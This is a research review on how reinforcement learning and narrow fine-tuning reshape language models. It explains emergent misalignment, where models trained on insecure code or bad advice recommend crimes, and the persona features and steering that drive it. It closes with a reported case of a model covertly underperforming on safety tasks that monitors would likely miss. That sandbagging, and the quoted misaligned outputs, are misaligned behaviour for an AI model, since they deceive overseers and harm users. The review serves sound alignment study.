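In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Given 128 attempts, the models could also solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct, which excludes lucky guesses.

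On problems of the length seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues also found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones, by up to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps studied problems that pretraining covers to different degrees. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming problems well, which leaves little ability for reinforcement learning to add, but it does not cover the synthetic tasks behind the more optimistic results as well.

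The models also needed a minimum of prior exposure. Zhang and colleagues varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in a second kind of story. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to that setting when the rate was zero or 0.1%, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

Improving a model's accuracy on each step can let it solve much longer problems, even if no single step is new. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves an 18-step problem about once in 10,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it solves the problem 15% of the time, an increase by a factor of almost 1,500. For a problem with twice as many steps, the factor would be about two million. Re-weighting whole behaviours cannot raise the success rate by a factor greater than the largest weight ratio, so gains that keep growing with problem length suggest that the behaviours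 themselves have improved.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, report an increase that may be of this kind. They pretrained a model on chains of simple rewriting rules, so they knew its pretraining distribution and could check every step it took. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions improved results at first, but the gains then levelled off because this training also reinforced invalid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse.

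Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, when they trained it to simplify logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model found valid short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before this training. If, for example, its chance of success was 50% within 16 attempts after training and 10% within 1,024 attempts before, the success rate per attempt would have risen about 400-fold. They describe the base model as supplying weak ingredients that training builds into reliable strategies.

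### Coverage and the cost of training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, provide a way to measure how far a good answer is from the base model. For a base model p and a target q, they define

Cov_N(q‖p) = the probability, for a response y drawn from q, that q(y|x)/p(y|x) ≥ N

Cov_N is the share of the target's responses that are at least N times rarer under the base model, so a low value means good coverage. If 70% of a target's responses are 10 times rarer under the base model, 20% are 1,000 times rarer and 10% are a million times rarer, then Cov_100 is 30% and Cov_10,000 is 10%. The KL divergence is 4.4, which corresponds to a typical factor of about 80 and does not show that 10% of the responses are almost out of reach.

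Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, succeeds if and only if coverage is good. With a number of attempts proportional to N, its score falls short of the target's by an amount on the order of Cov_N. They have no such theorem for reinforcement learning, and write only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary" for methods like GRPO.

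A simple calculation shows why it should matter there too. If all attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem's rewards, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The table shows the average number of groups of eight attempts needed to get one with a success.

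| Success rate per attempt | Pass@256 | Groups of eight needed | Weight ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | nearly 100% | 2 | 5 |
| 1% | 92% | 13 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 23% | 125 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.03% | 125,000 | 500,000 |

The table shows no point where selection ends and new ability begins. Each row requires more attempts from the base model than the one above, and eventually the number exceeds any budget. If training only re-weights a few behaviours, Cov_N is zero for every N above the largest weight ratio, so a moderate ratio guarantees that the base model could produce everything the trained model does in a moderate number of attempts.

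The number of attempts needed to get a correct answer can also fall during training. A model that practises on problems from the second row may become reliable enough to move other problems up from the fourth, so training at the edge of its ability can help it solve harder problems. Starting with the hardest problems would waste nearly every attempt. For the same reason, developers now often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, using hundreds of billions of tokens of text rich in reasoning. According to *Where RL Breaks* (2026), mid-training makes base models respond much better to reinforcement learning. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, splitting a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using it all for reinforcement learning.

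The base model that predicts text best isn't always the best starting point for later training. In an experiment with graph problems, Chen and colleagues found that the model's KL divergence from the data kept falling during pretraining while its coverage got worse. This can happen because KL divergence averages over all responses, whereas later training depends on the rare good ones.

### Longer training and larger models

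Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Where RL Breaks* cites ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues that argued for prolonged training, as evidence that it can, but adds that models still build new strategies only from skills they had before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) observed both selection of existing abilities and a gain in ability. The researchers examined 29 of the GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The base model solved every one within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5%. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even by a measure that ignored formatting, which the paper counts as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

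Cai and colleagues confirm the main finding of Yue and colleagues. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RLVR changed the average pass@256 by −0.5 points. A different method, repeated for three rounds, raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. In each round, they identified problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Twenty solutions per round is very few compared with ordinary distillation, but they come from outside the model, so reinforcement learning alone might not have produced this gain.

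The 2025 result therefore holds for ordinary RLVR on familiar kinds of problems, but it is not a general limit on what training can do. It would be a mistake to apply it to the strongest current systems. Yue and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and in 2026 much more capable systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

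Sampling could hardly measure how much the base model contributed to such a proof. If the base model would find the proof once in a billion attempts, no feasible number of samples could distinguish that rate from zero. A developer with access to both models could instead compute how much more likely the finished proof is under the trained model than under the base model. That figure would overstate the difference in their ability to prove the theorem if the base model favoured another proof. It would also depend on whether "base" means the model before or after mid-training, when it may have learned much of its reasoning.

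## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour broadly

Training on mathematics problems mainly changes how a model does mathematics, but some narrow training changes its behaviour much more broadly. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security hole. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

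How often narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment depends on the questions asked and on the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed beforehand. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that within the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, training on insecure code misaligns only the coding versions.

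The effect largely disappeared in two control conditions, one in which the assistant wrote secure code and another in which it wrote the same insecure code for a user who had asked for it as material for a security course. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* repeats the comparison with secure code for four models. GPT-4o rated the answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more aligned answers.

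| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The GPT models provide clearer evidence than the Qwen models. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the Qwen models' scores and made many of their answers incoherent, so part of their decline after fine-tuning on insecure code probably has little to do with the security holes.

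Fine-tuning on data other than code can also produce the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When someone asked a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

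### Why re-weighting predicts the spread

Suppose that a model's code comes from three personas: a competent assistant with a weight of 98.9%, a careless programmer with 1% and a saboteur with 0.1%. The assistant leaves an unmentioned security hole in 1% of its programs, the careless programmer in 20% and the saboteur in 50%. By Bayes' rule, three insecure examples in a row change the weights to 0.5%, 39% and 61% respectively. After ten, the saboteur's weight is 99.9%. A saboteur is more likely than an assistant to recommend a bank robbery, so if the new weights apply to every prompt, harmful answers become more common even on prompts that have nothing to do with code.

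The course control also fits this explanation. If the user asks for a security hole, all three personas will supply one, so the training examples don't favour any of them. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting in the same way. This technique adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, and the model then learns the behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned.

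The example also gives a reason the share of bad data matters. If 25% of a large training set is insecure, the careless programmer explains the data best, and if 75% is insecure, the saboteur does. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure. For health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause misalignment.

But these predictions depend on numbers that nobody has measured. If the careless programmer left holes in 60% of programs instead of 20%, that persona would end up with the most weight, and the model would become sloppy rather than malicious. The reader and the co-author on LessWrong disagreed on this point.

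Strict conditioning also predicts too large a change, though it does better at predicting the direction. In the example, ten insecure programs are enough for the saboteur to dominate, whereas fine-tuning on 6,000 real ones left most answers aligned. This might be because a saboteur would answer many questions normally, but it seems more likely that training moves the weights much less than Bayes' rule would.

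### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues looked for the personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, producing a dictionary of 2.1 million features, and then compared the model before and after fine-tuning.

1. They recorded how active each feature was on questions that tend to reveal misalignment, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
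2. They steered the original model with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes.
3. They selected the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, and checked that subtracting them made misaligned models behave better.
4. They read the documents that activated these ten features most.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, activated on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt a persona without rules. Several of the others activated on sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately bad advice. In every case Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activation separated misaligned models from aligned ones. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad,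 which was too little to produce any misaligned answers in their test.

The ten features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active. No model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of a single feature. So if fine-tuning re-weights personas, it raises several at once, in proportions that depend on the data. Re-weighting would also require that a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns reproduce each model's behaviour, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

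Reversing the misalignment took very little data. Wang and colleagues took the model they had misaligned with insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Afterwards, only one answer (0.1% of the total) still counted as misaligned, and it was ambiguous. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the advice was unrelated to the insecure code. This suggests that the original fine-tuning had given the model's ordinary assistant behaviour less weight but left it intact.

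Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the texts most closely connected with the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

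In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that starts from a trait instead of a fine-tuned model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes persona vectors as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. To find one, the researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that don't, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens it. Marks and colleagues point out that system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all move a model along the same vectors, which is what one would expect if training works like conditioning.

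These results don't show that the fine-tuned model is a re-weighted version of the original. Wang and colleagues' dictionary came from pretraining text, so it would tend to represent any change using old features, even if fine-tuning had also added something new. The crosscoder comparisons described earlier were designed to find such additions. Steering shows that an old feature is enough to produce misalignment, but adding a direction to a network's activations differs from giving one persona more weight without otherwise changing the mixture.

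### Later evidence on persona selection

*R²A* (2026) expresses the persona selection account as a mixture over personas. Under re-weighting, training can change which persona the model selects, but not how the model behaves as each persona.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports part of the account. A simple classifier could detect emotional content in the activations of base models as well as in those of their instruction-tuned versions, so alignment had not created that ability. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* puts the desired values into the pretraining data. At the end of pretraining, the resulting model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. A clear difference appeared only with post-training, which fits the idea that later training selects a persona that pretraining has supplied.

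Marks and colleagues also report an observation that strict conditioning does not explain well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one, and let the model complete the user's sentence. The model completed it with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model was close to even. If training changed only which persona the assistant has, it shouldn't affect how the user's coin lands. They suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over into other text, which is a change beyond the choice of persona.

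### A structure that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf identified the relevant directions in the model's activations before any harmful training. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code and medicine, and found that the differences largely lay in the same few directions.

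He then tested these directions by removing them and by adding them.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad advice, ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Bad advice, persona directions removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Bad advice, random directions removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

So the directions can produce broad misalignment, and this model didn't become broadly misaligned when they were removed during training. But removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice itself. The intervention may therefore have blocked all bad behaviour, rather than only preventing the narrow training from having broad effects. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

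Nadaf compares two explanations. On the inference account, which is the re-weighting view, bad examples are evidence about the speaker. On the accumulation account, training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour. The two accounts differ on what happens when a fixed amount of bad data is spread over more subjects. The inference account predicts more misalignment, because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad character than the same amount on one.

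Training on four subjects together raised the log probability of misaligned answers more than combining four separately trained changes did. But it also raised the log probability of aligned answers, and the shift towards misaligned answers relative to aligned ones was smaller than with the combined changes. The model's own answers were misaligned 26.9% of the time after training on four subjects and 15.4% on average after training on one, but chance could explain this gap.

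The course control, which pairs the same insecure code with an educational request, did not work in this model either. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code alone, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time when the educational request was included. Re-weighting predicts the opposite, although the rates are low and this was not one of the programming models in which insecure code is known to cause misalignment. Nadaf tested only one model, which had already been through alignment, so his results also do not show whether the directions came from pretraining.

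### Erosion, or one shared direction

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to fine-tuning weakening the model's safety training. If alignment makes only a small change to a base model that can produce any kind of text, further training on almost any subject might undo it.

Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a general explanation. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it had no refusal training to erode. Before fine-tuning, this model gave bad answers to a few kinds of question but was not broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o. The secure-code control is also evidence against the explanation, at least for the GPT models, because fine-tuning on secure code should erode safety training too.

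Safety training did make a difference under reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the version without safety training became much more misaligned than the safety-trained version. In re-weighting terms, safety training may have made a misaligned persona rare in the model's own attempts, leaving reinforcement learning few chances to reward it, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the bad answers directly. The written reasoning of some misaligned models also referred to such a persona, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" character.

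Huang and colleagues propose that a model can return quickly to its former behaviour because earlier alignment training leaves a trace in its probabilities. This trace makes later alignment training more effective, even after other fine-tuning has weakened the behaviour. They found this faster return in emergently misaligned models and in safety and sentiment experiments. It suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the alignment rather than erased it, though a faster return would also be expected if fine-tuning had put a wrapper over an intact ability.

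Another proposal is that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets moves the network in the same direction. This can be compatible with re-weighting, since a network has to represent a persona's weight somehow. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) offers some support for a shared direction. It ranks attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, by their role in misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in every fine-tuned model.

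However, the direction is not the same for every dataset. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the cosine similarity between the directions from different models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

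Nadaf found much closer agreement, but the three trained models he compared had all learned from bad advice. The evidence therefore favours a direction shared among similar datasets over a single direction for every case. In re-weighting terms, this would mean that insecure code and bad advice increase the weight of different personas.

### Learned associations

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model's new behaviour carries over most strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They grouped similar prompts and averaged each group's scores,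 which makes correlations look stronger than they would be for single prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used activations from before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores after it.

A decline in harm with distance is consistent with re-weighting, because a persona can be more common on some prompts than on others. Shared ratios can still be tested. If fine-tuning and an instruction to be evil both raise the weight of the same persona, they should have the most effect on the same prompts. Li and colleagues compared the two effects using models trained on insecure code. The table gives the correlation between distance and harm.

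| | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Told to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 |
| Shown eight evil answers | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Only in Olmo does the instruction produce the same pattern as fine-tuning, and the examples don't produce it in any model. If the instruction made the evil persona take over completely, distance would be irrelevant. That could explain the results for the instruction, but not the row for the examples, where the answers were less harmful on average than after fine-tuning. The results are strong evidence against a single evil persona with one weight ratio for all prompts.

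They do not rule out a narrower persona, such as a programmer who gives bad technical advice. Li and colleagues also found that misalignment fell by about half on average when the training data presented the same content as code instead of advice. Someone who writes a function that returns bad medical advice may just be following an odd instruction, so re-weighting could explain this result too. But that explanation would come after the fact, and re-weighting explains nothing if a new persona can be added to fit each result.

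Misalignment is harder to explain when the training data contain no bad behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tunes models on responses that are all appropriate in their context, then tests the models in a different context where the same behaviour is wrong. Misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29–51%. On privacy, they rose from at most 2.4% to 12–31%. The training data contained no evidence of a malicious speaker, so the simpler explanation is that the models learned to associate a kind of request with a kind of response and applied it too broadly.

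An experiment with bird names favours re-weighting instead. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved on unrelated subjects as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Re-weighting predicts this result if the model is treated as a mixture of behaviours from different periods, because old bird names are evidence that a text is old. Erosion of safety training doesn't predict it, because neither the bird names nor the telegraph answer is unsafe. Similarity to the training prompts doesn't obviously predict it either, since the telegraph has little in common with birds except the period.

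*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* warns that explaining such results afterwards is different from predicting them for a new dataset. The bird names could instead have taught the model to be old-fashioned only about animals.

A model can also learn a harmful narrow behaviour without becoming generally misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites work that achieved this by adding a KL term in training. The model's behaviour then changes on some prompts and not on others, which re-weighting broad personas by a single set of ratios cannot produce. Training therefore tends towards broad misalignment, but the network can learn the narrow behaviour alone.

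### Whether the personas themselves change

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tests the assumption that the behaviours stay fixed. The researchers asked models to answer a morality questionnaire as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. If fine-tuning only made a malicious assistant more common, models told to play a different character should still answer much as they did before.

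GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers to the same question in the same role also became less consistent. Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning itself, and insecure code added to it. A loss of general ability does not seem to be the cause, since none of the four models became detectably less accurate on a broad test of knowledge.

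The questionnaire also allows a rough test of the span. When the original models played a toxic character, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. A mixture of that character and the ordinary assistant should give average ratings between the two. But when the models trained on insecure code answered as themselves, they still rated care and fairness highly, and most of them rated nearly every moral value highly. The toxic characters the researchers tried do not explain this pattern, although an untested persona might.

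### A case that re-weighting cannot yet classify

Covert underperformance, in which a model does worse than it could without saying so, is harder to classify. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that the company's GPT-6 Astra model does this on safety tasks it doesn't like. In the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, OpenAI wrote that it would probably fail to catch a covert attempt to underperform.

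Training could produce such behaviour by giving more weight to an existing persona that quietly resists work it objects to, or by teaching the model a new strategy. To distinguish these, researchers would first need a reliable way to detect covert failures. They would then have to look for the same kind of failure in earlier checkpoints and measure whether it became more frequent without otherwise changing.
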